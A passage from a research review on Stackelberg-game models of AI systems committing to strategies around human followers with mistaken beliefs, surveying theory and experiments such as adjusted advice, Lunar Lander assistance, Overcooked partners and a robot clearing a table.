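*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) uses the same kind of mixture for a leader that has estimated the follower's payoffs. If the inducibility gap is more than five times the error ε, the leader's loss is at most proportional to ε divided by the gap. Whether a leader's model is accurate enough therefore depends on the size of the gap. An estimate that is good enough when the driver strongly prefers one response may be useless when the driver is nearly indifferent whatever the car does.

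Protection against a wrong model of the follower has to be designed for the particular game. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the ordinary best commitment falls short of the robust value by at least a quarter of the payoff scale, and so does the commitment that ignores the follower's payoffs and prepares for the worst possible response. Finding the best robust commitment is harder than finding the ordinary one. It is NP-hard even to approximate closely when the follower has many actions, but manageable when the follower has only a few. If δ is below the inducibility gap, the leader can use the simple mixture from the proof instead.

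A leader with several followers faces a further uncertainty, because the followers may settle on any of several equilibria. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) accepts that a single indifferent follower might choose the action that is better for the leader, but treats uncertainty about which equilibrium several followers will reach as a serious problem. Its leader prepares for the worst equilibrium, including approximate ones.

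### When the follower infers the commitment from experience

The leader may know the follower's payoffs exactly and still be wrong about what the follower thinks the leader has committed to. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower that sees N past actions of the leader and best-responds to their frequencies. Unlike in Bagwell's objection, this follower never doubts that the leader is committed, but it doesn't know the probabilities the leader has committed to.

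In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, the leader plays its first action with probability *p*. It gets *p* if the follower believes that *p* is at most 1/2, and −*p* otherwise. If the follower observed the commitment perfectly, the leader would choose *p* = 1/2 and get 1/2. But if the follower only sees N actions and N is odd, it is as likely to overestimate this *p* as to underestimate it, so the leader averages 0. They give this average for every finite N. When N is even, however, the leader does a little better, because the follower sometimes sees the first action in exactly half of its observations (the average payoff is 1/4 when N = 2). This advantage disappears as N grows.

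More observations shrink the follower's error but do not make it less likely to fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Muthukumar and Sahai prove this for games where the leader has two actions. If the best commitment is mixed and the leader's payoff jumps there, the payoff stays below the Stackelberg value by an amount that does not shrink to zero, however many actions the follower observes.

The remedy is again to move away from the boundary. Suppose the driver remembers the last 100 trips and overrides if at least a quarter of them used the fast lane. A car that takes the fast lane exactly a quarter of the time gets about 4.2 on average. If it takes the fast lane about 15% of the time, the driver almost never overrides and the car gets about 6.3. If the driver remembers only ten trips, the car does best by taking the fast lane 4% or 5% of the time, which gets it about 6.06, hardly more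 than always taking the middle lane.

Muthukumar and Sahai show that, with a suitable margin, the loss shrinks at close to the rate 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so four times as many observations roughly halve it. This requires that the set of commitments leading to the desired response have a nonempty interior, and that N be large compared with the number of actions the leader mixes. In simulations of randomly drawn security games with five targets, the ordinary best commitment did badly on average even after many observations, while the adjusted one approached the Stackelberg value at the predicted rate.

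A leader can also gain when the follower misjudges its strategy. In a zero-sum game, any such mistake helps the leader, because the follower's best response is the worst one for the leader. Muthukumar and Sahai give a zero-sum example in which a follower who has seen only one action concedes 3/4 instead of 1/2. In general, though, they prove that the leader can't beat the Stackelberg value by more than an amount of order 1/√N, where N is the number of the leader's actions the follower has seen.

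A leader that commits to a pure strategy needs no margin, because the follower sees the same action every time. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) makes the more general point that a leader may do better with a strategy that is easy to infer, even if another strategy would be better with a fully informed follower.

### Learning from the follower's responses

A leader that is wrong about the follower can try to correct its model. If the driver knew each commitment and always best-responded, the car could do this quickly. On each trip it would try a share of fast lane, see whether the driver accepted, and so halve the range of possible thresholds. After ten trips, it would know the highest acceptable share to within 0.1 percentage points, though the driver would override the car on some of those trips.

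A leader can learn more from a follower who best-responds imperfectly than from one who does so exactly. A driver who best-responds exactly always accepts a commitment with 20% fast lane, whether the driver's error factor is 5 or 4.9. If the driver's odds of accepting are instead *e* to the power 10*d*, the rule from the previous section, where *d* is the perceived advantage of accepting, the driver accepts 73% of the time at a factor of 5 and 88% of the time at 4.9. The car can then tell the two drivers apart by repeating the same commitment and counting how often each accepts. This is the "blessing of bounded rationality" in the subtitle of *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*.

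Gan and colleagues show that a learner can get within ε of the Stackelberg value with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², if the inducibility gap is larger than ε. But their learner chooses both players' actions and observes noisy payoffs for both, which suits training in a simulator. A car on the road can't make the driver override, and it can't observe the payoff the driver expected.

Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023) assume much less in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*. Their leader does not know the follower's payoffs and observes only its actions. The follower does not see the leader's current commitment but makes calibrated forecasts of it. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Here, the forecasts only have to be right on average over the rounds in which the follower chose a given response, and this must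 hold over any long stretch of the game.

They prove that the leader's average payoff can approach the Stackelberg value but can't exceed it in the long run. The lane example shows why it can't. On the trips where the driver accepts, the driver's average forecast for the fast lane is at most a quarter. If the forecasts are calibrated, the car's actual share of fast lane on those trips is also at most a quarter, so its average payoff on them is at most 6.5. The car therefore gains no lasting advantage by using the middle lane until the driver comes to expect it and then switching to the fast lane.

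To reach the ceiling, the leader experiments until it finds a nearly optimal commitment, then repeats it. It has to hold each trial commitment long enough for the follower's forecasts to adjust, so how fast the leader learns depends on how quickly the follower becomes calibrated. The guarantee also requires that the follower would choose the desired response across a whole region of beliefs, not just at a single point.

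This follower chooses its best response in each round without considering what the leader will learn from it. A more calculating driver might override the car's choice of the middle lane for a while to teach it to use the slow lane. Under the driver's model, each override lowers the driver's payoff by 0.5, and each later trip in the slow lane raises it by 1.

Learning is harder if the follower is also finding out its own payoffs. Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, prove that no pair of learning methods can then guarantee both players their Stackelberg payoffs. Their proof compares two games that differ only in one of the follower's payoffs, where *s* is a tiny number:

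| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's first action | 0.6, *s* | 0.2, and either 0 or 2*s* |
| Leader's second action | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the uncertain payoff is 0, the follower answers the first action with the first response, and the leader should get 0.6. If it is 2*s*, the follower would switch to the second response, so the leader should play its second action, which gives the follower 0.6. Players who see only noisy payoffs can't tell the two games apart for a long time, so they must behave the same way in both. If they often play the first action and first response together, the follower gets almost nothing in the second game, but if they seldom do, the leader gets at most 0.5 in the first.

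This is consistent with the result for calibrated followers, because Haghtalab and colleagues fix the game and let the number of rounds grow, whereas Donahue and colleagues fix the number of rounds and then choose *s* small enough to defeat the players. Donahue and colleagues also use a more forgiving benchmark, which allows for small errors by the other player. Against it, they find methods whose total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than about T to the power 2/3, so the limit on the average shortfall per round falls about tenfold when the number of rounds grows a thousandfold. Their leader waits until the follower has partly settled down before drawing conclusions, because otherwise it would mistake the follower's experiments for preferences.

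### Asking the follower

When the players cooperate, the leader can ask the follower for information. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2021) considers a provider who promises to make something ready for a recipient, as a chef might for a waiter. The provider commits to a time and a minimum probability of being ready by then. It knows how much each commitment would reduce its own payoff, but it is unsure which of several models describes the recipient and assigns a probability to each.

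The provider offers a few commitments and states how much it values each one. The recipient adds its own value for each commitment to the provider's and picks the one with the highest total. A good set of offers makes the expected total of the commitment the recipient picks as high as possible.

The provider needs to consider only some of the probabilities between 0 and 1. For a given time, as the promised probability rises, the provider's value falls and the recipient's value rises, both along lines made of straight segments that get steeper. The highest total must therefore lie at an end of the range or where the provider's line bends. The provider can find these points by repeatedly halving intervals. It then composes the question with a greedy method, for which Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the result falls short of the best set of offers.

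Adding the two values works because each agent is right about its own part of the problem. Our driver, however, has mistaken accident figures and would bring them into the total by choosing among the three lanes this way. The car would do better to find which commitments the driver would accept and choose among those using its own figures.

But then the driver has a reason to lie. By the driver's model, the slow lane is worth 3 and the middle lane only 2. If the driver claims that they would override any choice but the slow lane, and the car believes it, the driver gets the preferred lane. So players who share a goal may still answer dishonestly when they disagree about how to reach it.

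### A partner that keeps changing

*Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that there is a fixed model to find. Two agents share a reward function and repeat a task over T episodes. One agent knows how the environment works, and the other changes its policy between episodes in an unknown way, as a driver might while getting used to an autopilot. After each episode, the agents see each other's policies.

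The first agent can adapt to changes in the second agent's policy if they are small enough. Radanovic and colleagues suppose that, over T episodes, the second agent's policy changes by at most order T^(−α) per episode. They measure the first agent's regret, which is how much more it would have earned by using the best single policy against the same sequence of second-agent policies. Their algorithms rely mainly on recent episodes, and total regret grows no faster than T^(1 − 3α/7) or T^(1/4), whichever is larger. The bound on average regret per episode shrinks roughly as T^(−0.43) if α is 1, and as T^(−0.21) if α is 1/2. If α is 0, the changes don't have to shrink as T grows, and the problem is computationally intractable under a standard assumption from cryptography.

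A player can have low regret and still do badly, because regret is measured with the partner's behaviour held fixed. Suppose the driver overrides on every trip. The car's choice of lane then makes no difference, so a car that always chooses the fast lane has no regret and gets 2.3. If it had chosen the middle lane instead, the driver would have stopped overriding and the car would have done much better.

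Radanovic and colleagues assume that the task is smooth, which limits how much damage a bad partner can do. Two numbers, λ and μ, describe this limit. Over many long episodes, an agent with vanishing regret secures at least λ/(1 + μ) of the joint optimum. In the lane example, this share can be at most 2.3/8, or 29%, so the best possible guarantee is 2.3, the naive value. Adapting to a partner therefore doesn't replace steering when the payoff depends mainly on how the partner responds.

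### Correcting the model in mid-game

Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, in the 2026 version of *When the Correct Model Fails*, show that a leader that revises its plan during the game should not always want the correct model of the follower as early as possible. The leader announces a plan for all the steps, and the follower best-responds to it. Partway through, the leader updates its belief about the follower and announces a new plan, which the follower had not expected.

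In their first example, both players push a quantity towards zero over five steps. The leader's cost depends on the size of that quantity and its own effort, but not on the follower's effort. The leader re-plans after three steps. In one case, it holds the correct belief throughout. In the other, it holds the same wrong belief throughout, that the follower is more willing to work than it is. The last column gives the approximate cost if the leader had kept to its first plan, calculated from their published controls.

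| Leader's belief | Cost before re-planning | Cost after | Total | Total without re-planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,443.2 | 50.7 | 1,493.9 | 1,650 |
| Wrong | 1,227.7 | 162.9 | 1,390.6 | 1,920 |

The wrong belief leads to a total cost 7% lower than the correct belief does. Under either belief, the leader first announces that it will push the wrong way towards the end, and this threat makes the follower work harder from the start. When the time comes, the leader re-plans and drops the threat. The leader with the wrong belief does less itself and induces even more effort from the follower, so it gains more from dropping the threat. If both leaders had followed their first plans, the correct belief would have led to a much lower cost.

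Economists call a plan like this time-inconsistent, meaning that the leader would want to change it later even if it learned nothing new. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues also study leaders whose policies depend on the current state and remain optimal whenever the leader re-plans. A wrong belief can still help such a leader. In their second example, the leader's cost is 299.4 with a wrong belief and 347.2 with the correct one. The mistaken leader expects the follower to do nearly everything and hardly acts, so the follower takes over most of the work. A leader with the correct belief could lower its cost by the same amount by committing to do little, but a leader that optimises one step at a time can't commit.

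The two-step lane example works the same way. With the driver's exact model, the car gets only 2.3, because the driver foresees that the car would take the fast lane after the handover and refuses to hand over. A car that wrongly believed the driver could still override would choose the quarter mixture to prevent an override. The driver, knowing this, would hand over just as if the car had promised to choose that mixture, and the pair would get nearly 6.5.

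These cases are exceptions. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each of several versions of an encounter in which the leader tries to avoid a follower who may be chasing it, avoiding it or ignoring it. Wrong beliefs sometimes gave the lowest cost when the follower was chasing or avoiding. But on average, the correct belief came closest to the lowest cost, wrong beliefs did much worse, and a leader that updated its belief from observations was nearly optimal. A leader that commits once and keeps its commitment can't do better with a wrong model than with the correct one, since the Stackelberg value is by definition the most any commitment can achieve.

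### When each player assumes that the other shares its view

A naive leader may also draw wrong conclusions from what it observes. In *Misspecified Bayesian Learning by Strategic Players*, Murooka and Yamamoto (2021) study two players who act simultaneously in every period and learn about an unknown fact from a noisy joint result. One player has a fixed, mistaken belief about something else, such as their own ability. In one version of the model both players know that they disagree about this, and in the other each assumes that the other shares their view of the world.

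In both versions, beliefs settle under certain conditions, but not necessarily on the truth. Suppose Alice and Bob work on a project whose output is their total hours plus the project's unknown quality. Alice expects Bob to put in three hours, but he puts in two. The output is one unit lower than she expected. She can't see his hours, so she concludes that the project is one unit worse than it is. If she works less on worse projects, her mistake about Bob also lowers her own effort.

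Each player's reaction then feeds back to the other. When the disagreement is common knowledge, Murooka and Yamamoto calculate the total effect as the effect of the bias on the biased player alone multiplied by 1/(1 − *rs*), where *r* and *s* are how much each player changes their action when the other's rises by one unit. If *r* and *s* are both 1/2 or both −1/2, the interaction magnifies the effect by a third. If one is 1/2 and the other is −1/2, it reduces the effect by a fifth.

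Whether the partner knows about the bias can reverse the result. In an example of a joint project, Bob's overconfidence can raise his payoff if Alice knows about it and lower his payoff if she doesn't. Biases can also spread, as when students who don't know that a teacher is prejudiced against their group come to think less of their own ability.

A naive car can go wrong in the same way as Murooka and Yamamoto's players, although those players don't make commitments. Suppose the car assumes that the driver shares its accident figures, but the driver overrides the fast lane every time. The car's conclusion depends on what it is unsure about. If it is unsure how much time the fast lane saves, it will conclude that the benefit is below 4.3, not 10, and switch to the middle lane. The driver accepts, the pair gets 6, and nothing that happens afterwards reveals the car's mistake. If the car is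 instead unsure how much effort it takes to override, it will conclude that the driver enjoys taking over. It then sees nothing to fix, and the pair stays at 2.3.

### Whether the leader's beliefs have to be accurate

In the first of those cases, the car is completely wrong about the driver and still helps. This bears on the claim that Dimitrakakis and colleagues base on their simulations in the preprint *Multi-view Sequential Games*, that the AI's beliefs about the human's model "are not required to be accurate". They no longer make this claim in the abstract of the later conference paper, where they say that the agent with the correct model, meaning the correct model of the world, can steer the other.

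The claim is compatible with the fragility of the best commitment, because a helper can be useful without being close to optimal. The following table shows what happens when the driver's true error factor is 5 and the car plans for a different one:

| Factor the car assumes | Its commitment | Value it expects | Value it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | Fast | 8 | 2.3 |
| 4.5 | 60% fast, 40% middle | 7.2 | 2.3 |
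| 5 | 25% fast, 75% middle | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 5.5 | 4% fast, 96% middle | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 83% middle, 17% slow | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 30% middle, 70% slow | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If the car underestimates the driver's fear, the pair gets only the naive value, even when the estimate is much closer to the truth than the naive assumption. With any overestimate, the car does better and gets at least 3.8, because in the limit of extreme overestimates it takes the slow lane. A car that assumes a factor of 10, twice the true factor, still gets nearly twice the naive value.

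So a leader can manage with a poor model if it knows which kind of error is safe and chooses its commitment to err in that direction. Simple commitments often err in the safe direction without any calculation. In the highway simulation, an AI that never randomised did almost as well as one that did. In the lane example, the best pure commitment tolerates an error of about 12% in the driver's factor, while the best mixture tolerates none. Some games have no safe direction. If the follower gives the desired response only within a narrow band of commitments, a leader can miss the band on either side. The inducibility gap is then small, and the leader needs an accurate model.

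## Experiments with people as followers

A human follower may not best-respond according to any fixed model. People misunderstand what a leader is doing, learn from it, and sometimes test how the leader reacts. So a leader can plan around them only if their responses are predictable enough, and doing so helps only if it works better than naively assuming that people see the task as the leader does.

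### Whether people best-respond

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible by moving a mouse. The circle's size showed the person's cost, which depended on both the mouse position and the action of an AI system with its own cost to minimise. Thirty people played each version of the game, in trials of 25 seconds.

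In some trials, the AI kept its action fixed at its Nash equilibrium value. People then settled close to the mouse position that was best against this action. They knew nothing about the cost functions, so immediate feedback was enough for them to approximate their best response to a fixed commitment.

In the other trials, the AI kept adjusting its action to reduce its own cost, at one of four speeds. People again ended up near the Nash equilibrium when it adjusted slowly, but play moved to the Stackelberg equilibrium, with the person as leader, when it adjusted quickly. When a person tries a new position against a fast AI, the circle shows a cost that already includes the AI's reply, so the person can find the best commitment by looking for the smallest circle, without working out how the AI behaves. With a slow AI, the circle shows the cost of the new position against the AI's old action,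 and the same search leads to the Nash equilibrium.

From the published cost functions, we can calculate what was at stake for the person in the main version of the game:

| Outcome, with the person as leader | Person's cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Joint optimum | −0.85 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | −0.07 |
| Naive policy | 0.04 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.21 |

In this game, the loss from disagreement (0.78) is much larger than the gain from modelling the follower (0.11), but the players disagree about goals rather than facts.

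In another version, people also saw a map of the costs at nearby positions, which moved their choices towards the Nash equilibrium. The map showed what the costs would be if the AI's action stayed the same, so it encouraged people to ignore the AI's reply. Isa and colleagues report medians without significance tests, but the shift between the two equilibria appeared in every version of the game.

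### Advice that people will accept

Finding a best response is harder when there is no feedback and the right answer is unintuitive. In *When Suboptimal Rules*, Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues (2015) asked whether an adviser in this situation should recommend the best action or a slightly worse one that people are more likely to accept. They recruited 300 people online to play one of two games, with 50 people per game in each of three conditions: no advice, optimal advice and adjusted advice.

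In the company game, the player bids for a company whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the owner knows the value, and the owner accepts any bid above it. The company is worth *x* times as much to the player. Suppose *x* is 1.5 and the player bids 60. The owner accepts only if the value is below 60, so the value averages 30 when the sale goes through. The company is then worth 45 on average to the player, who has paid 60. When *x* is below 2, every bid above 0 loses money on average, so the best bid is 0. When *x* is above 2, the best bid is 100.

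Without advice, people made the best bid only 3% of the time. The adjusted advice was a compromise between the best bid and what people find plausible. It was about 11 instead of 0 when *x* was 1.6, and about 86 instead of 100 when *x* was 2.2. The table gives the share of bids within 10 of the best one:

| Advice | *x* below 2 | *x* above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 35% | 43% |
| Adjusted | 40% | 64% |

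Elmalech and colleagues found a significant difference among the three conditions (p < 0.001), but a test of all three together doesn't show that adjusted advice beat optimal advice. A rough calculation suggests that it did when *x* was above 2, where the difference of 21 percentage points is about twice its standard error even if we count each person's five bids as one. The difference of 5 points for lower *x* could easily be chance. However, this measure puts the adjusted advice at a disadvantage, because a person who followed it exactly when *x* was 1.6 or 1.8 would have bid more than 10 away from the best bid.

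Optimal advice is the best advice for someone who will accept it, so it corresponds to naive play. Adjusted advice is an attempt at the Stackelberg value, but probably not the best one, because Elmalech and colleagues chose their formulas by judgement rather than by optimising them. The joint optimum is the profit of a player who always follows optimal advice. This profit averages 15 over the ten values of *x* in the experiment.

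Adjusting the advice reduces what people earn by following it. When *x* is 2.2, a bid of 100 earns 10 on average, while the adjusted bid of 86 earns 7.4. If people who reject the advice bid 50 and earn 2.5, adjusting it is worthwhile only when about 50% more people follow it as a result.

For values of *x* between 2 and 3, between 16% and 30% of people bid 100 after the adviser had suggested less. They seem to have used the advice to choose a direction and then gone further than it recommended, rather than simply accepting or ignoring it.

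When *x* was 1 or 3, the two advisers gave identical advice, but people made better bids if they had been getting adjusted advice in the other games. Elmalech and colleagues think these people had come to trust the adviser more. Since nobody saw any results until the end, the trust must have come from advice that looked sensible. A follower's response to one recommendation therefore depended on the adviser's whole policy, which is a reason to choose the policy as a whole.

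In the other game, people estimated the probability that two students in a class share a birthday. When the adviser gave the correct figure, between 28% and 38% of answers were still more than 20 percentage points off, depending on the size of the class. When the adviser deliberately gave a somewhat wrong figure, the share fell to between 16% and 32%. Average accuracy improved, but people who trusted the adviser completely would have done better with the truth.

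Levy and Sarne (2016), in *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction*, designed advice for people who use the same adviser many times. They tested two methods on hundreds of participants, one meant to raise users' profit and the other their satisfaction. They compared both with no advice, optimal advice, and adjusted advice designed for a single use. Each method achieved its aim and did at least as well as these alternatives on the other measure.

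### Controls that match the player's beliefs

In the company game, people make a mistake in reasoning. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives a closer example of a disagreement about how actions lead to outcomes. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and they flew as if gravity were weaker than it was.

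The system inferred what players believed by searching for the game physics under which their actions would have been close to optimal. It found that they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. For each command, the system then used the inferred physics to predict where the player expected the spacecraft to go, and fired whichever thruster came closest to taking it there in the real game.

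Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without it, switching halfway, and the order varied between people to balance out the effect of practice. With help, people landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The effect was large enough to be clear with only 12 people.

Playing without help also serves as the naive condition, because a system that assumed the player already knew the real physics would have carried out every command unchanged. The system models the follower only in the assisted condition. Nobody measured the joint optimum, which would be something like the score of a perfect autopilot.

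Players didn't feel that the system was taking over, even though it changed their commands. Their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also gave commands much faster, at 84 a minute instead of 18. The system's model of the player came from unassisted play, so it didn't account for this change. Part of the benefit therefore came from the players' response to the new controls, which the designers had not calculated.

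It is less clear how much of the benefit came from modelling the players' beliefs. The assisted spacecraft flew 30% more slowly on average, and slower flight might help players regardless of their beliefs. A third condition, with a system that only damped the controls, would have separated the two effects.

The system used one model for everyone, based on the pooled play of earlier participants. Reddy and colleagues checked afterwards that each person's own play led to the same model, so separate models were not needed. If most people make the same mistake, an assistant can start with a good model of a user it has never met.

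### Partners trained on human play

By 2019, AI systems had beaten strong human players at several games after practising against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that self-play suits competition better than cooperation. A self-play agent expects a partner just like itself, and a partner's unexpected mistake in a cooperative game hurts both players, whereas an opponent's unexpected mistake in a zero-sum game can only help the agent.

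Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot and deliver the soup. They compared three kinds of AI partner: one trained by self-play, one trained with a small population of similar agents, and one trained with a model that imitated human players. They had recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, and they used half of them to build this model and the other half to build a separate simulated human for testing.

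Sixty people, recruited online, each played in five kitchens with one kind of partner. The partner trained on the human model scored higher than both other partners in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Across all five kitchens, it did significantly better than the self-play partner (p = 0.01) and the population-trained partner (p < 0.01).

The result against self-play depends on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, some because they were incomplete and others because the person mostly watched the AI or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the difference from self-play was no longer significant (p = 0.06). The analysis also treats games as independent observations although each person played several, which probably makes all of these results look more certain than they are.

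Carroll and colleagues suspect that the uncooperative players wanted to see what would make the AI fail, and so didn't share its goal while they played.

All three values have counterparts in this study, but only in simulation. Two self-play agents paired together scored close to the joint optimum. A self-play agent paired with a simulated human scored far lower, which corresponds to the naive value. An agent trained with that same simulated human scored between the two, which corresponds roughly to the Stackelberg value. Part of the remaining loss comes from the simulated human's lack of skill rather than from disagreement.

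The advantage of modelling people was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues think this is because real people adapt. For example, self-play agents kept to one route for delivering soup even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to move, which the simulated human couldn't learn to do. A naive agent that always does the same thing is at least a predictable leader, so people can work around it.

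The partner trained on human play was more flexible. It kept to the shorter path when it was fetching soup, but usually let the person choose the route when it was carrying onions. It did no better than the other partners in the two kitchens where the human model was poor.

These agents were small neural networks, each trained for a single kitchen, so the size of the differences is weak evidence about current systems. Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better for an agent trained on many layouts. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) studies how to choose the layouts for such training. With a simulated human as partner, agents coordinated better in all five test layouts when the training layouts were chosen based on the agents' scores rather than on an estimate of how far those scores fell short of the best possible.

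*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) includes experiments with people and reports that social norms make an AI system a more compatible partner. Norms would be useful for a leader to learn because they make strangers more predictable.

### A robot that fails on purpose

In all these studies, the leader works around what people believe. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot that could change it. A person and a robot cleared a table together three times. The robot could not lift a bottle full of water at the far end of the table, and it was likely to knock a bin off the table when it reached for the near bottle. The person didn't know either of these things. The table shows how many objects they cleared:

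| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the near bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

This is a Stackelberg game in which the players share a goal but have different models of the world. The robot chooses a row, and the person then chooses the column that seems best to them. At first, the person sees no reason to do anything but clear cups.

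Nikolaidis and colleagues compared two robots that made different assumptions about how people learn. The first assumed that a person who sees an action fail will probably learn how to respond to that action only. This robot tried to pick up both bottles from the start, accepting an early failure to show the person what it couldn't do. The second assumed that a person who learns at all learns how to respond to every action. This robot began with the near bottle and then tried to pick up both, expecting the person to have realised that the far bottle needed emptying.

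Sixty people each worked with one version of the robot. The robot with the more limited assumption cleared 42% more objects when it had to infer what people had learned, and 52% more when it was told (p < 0.001 for the effect of the assumption). Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the choices of ten people who worked with the other robot. Six of them had not emptied the bottle by the second round.

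But a naive robot would plan as if the person already knew its limits, so it would also try to pick up both bottles every time and would do just as well as the winning robot. The experiment therefore shows that planning with a wrong model of how people learn can be worse than planning with no such model, as it was in this experiment.

The naive policy works here only because there are three rounds. Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed that a person who sees an action fail has a 90% chance of learning how to respond to it. With that figure, the expected totals are:

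| Number of rounds | Always idle | Always the near bottle | Always both bottles (naive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.8 | 7.6 |

In a single round, a robot that models the person should stay idle, and it gains 2 objects over the naive robot. The gain falls to 0.4 objects with two rounds and disappears with three, because the person has time to learn from the robot's failure and use that knowledge.

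The loss from disagreement also shrank during the experiment. The joint optimum is 4 objects a round, or 12 in total. Of eleven people who worked with the winning robot, three emptied the bottle in the first round, about eight in the second, and all eleven in the third. If they also moved the bin, they cleared about 8 objects on average, which is about 4 fewer than the optimum, and almost all of that loss came in the first two rounds.

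### Short tasks and missing benchmarks

Few of these experiments were built to separate the loss to disagreement from the gain from modelling the follower, and none measured both with people:

| Study | People | Naive condition | Condition that models the person | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elmalech and colleagues, company game | 50 per condition | Optimal advice | Adjusted advice | Known exactly |
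| Reddy and colleagues | 12, each in both conditions | No assistance | Commands interpreted by the player's beliefs | Not measured |
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 in three conditions | Self-play partner | Partner trained on human play | In simulation only |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues | 60 in four conditions | None, but the same actions as the winning robot | Robot that expects people to learn one action at a time | Known exactly |

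Unless the joint optimum is known, a large improvement from the assistant could be nearly all of what the pair was losing or only a small part of it. In Lunar Lander, players rated the statement "I didn't crash" at 3 out of 7 even with help, so much of the loss probably remained.

The tasks were also short, which limited how much people could learn. In simulations of many random tasks, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that the advantage of the better assumption shrank over a large number of rounds. This is consistent with the experiment in which people learned to step aside for a stubborn cook. Short experiments may therefore overstate how much an assistant gains by modelling its user when it is used for months.

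However, some mistakes don't go away quickly. On average, the Lunar Lander players disagreed that they had improved over their 45 rounds without help. They saw the spacecraft crash repeatedly, but the crashes didn't show what was wrong with their idea of its physics. The robot's failure was easier to learn from, particularly because the experimenter told people that the motors had exceeded their limits. Differences between the players' models seem to last longer when the outcome doesn't clearly show its cause.

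### Opponents as followers

In experiments on security games, by comparison, the follower is an opponent, with a person playing the attacker. As in the lane example, the best commitment against a perfect follower often leaves that follower almost indifferent.

In the earlier game with two targets, the defender gets about 0.75 from a perfect attacker by guarding the less valuable target slightly more than half the time. If the attacker makes errors by the same rule as the imperfect driver, with odds of *e* to the power 10*d*, it picks each target about half the time, and the defender gets 0.38. The defender can raise this to 0.64 by guarding the less valuable target 66% of the time, which makes the attacker's choice more reliable.

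James Pita and colleagues tested this idea in 2010 with 218 people, who played 2,960 games based on security at Los Angeles International Airport. Their strategy allowed for attackers who choose a target slightly worse than the best, and for people's tendency to see unfamiliar probabilities as closer to equal than they are. It earned the defender significantly more than the optimal strategy against a perfect attacker. In 2011, Rong Yang and colleagues got better results with a rule like the one in the example, in which attackers make large errors less often than small ones.

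So allowing for human error helps a leader whether the follower is a partner or an opponent. The robot could also gain by showing the person its limits, but a defender who corrected an attacker's mistakes might only make the attacks more effective.

Opponents can also try to influence the leader. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had 64 people play two blocks of 100 rounds of a competitive game against each other. They fitted three kinds of learning rule to each person's choices. The simplest repeats actions that have been rewarded, another responds to how often the opponent has chosen each action, and the most sophisticated also accounts for how the player's own choices affect the opponent. The most sophisticated rule was the best fit for most people, and the simplest for fewer than 10%.

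Both players had the same payoff in equilibrium, but one was tempted by a large reward for the action they should choose less often. Only 15% of the tempted players outscored their opponents. The more sophisticated tempted players lost by less because they stayed closer to the equilibrium. The results were similar when another 76 people played against algorithms.

Griessinger and colleagues describe the player without the temptation as a leader, but neither player could commit. The player without the temptation did well by predicting the other's habits and responding to them, as a follower does in a Stackelberg game.

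This result is a reason for caution about theories in which the follower simply best-responds in every round. If most people consider how their choices will affect an opponent, some may do the same with an assistant, like the calculating driver who overrides the car to teach it to use the slow lane.

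## Evidence from decision aids in use

Warehouse packers, shop managers and judges may use the same decision aid for months or years, far longer than a volunteer spends in an experiment. In many of these jobs, an algorithm recommends an action and a person decides whether to follow it, much as the human could override the AI in the simulated intervention games. The employer fixes the algorithm's rule in advance, so the rule is a kind of commitment. Overriding a recommendation usually takes some effort.

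Decision aids differ from those games in other ways too. The person normally sees each recommendation before responding, so randomising wouldn't help the algorithm the way it helped the car. The person may also know something that the algorithm doesn't, for example that a coat will fold flat into a small box. A packer who overrides the recommendation for that reason is right, unlike the driver in the lane example, who overrides because of a mistake. The employer and the packer may also want slightly different things, since the employer pays for the boxes and the packer supplies the effort.

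### A packing algorithm that predicts overrides

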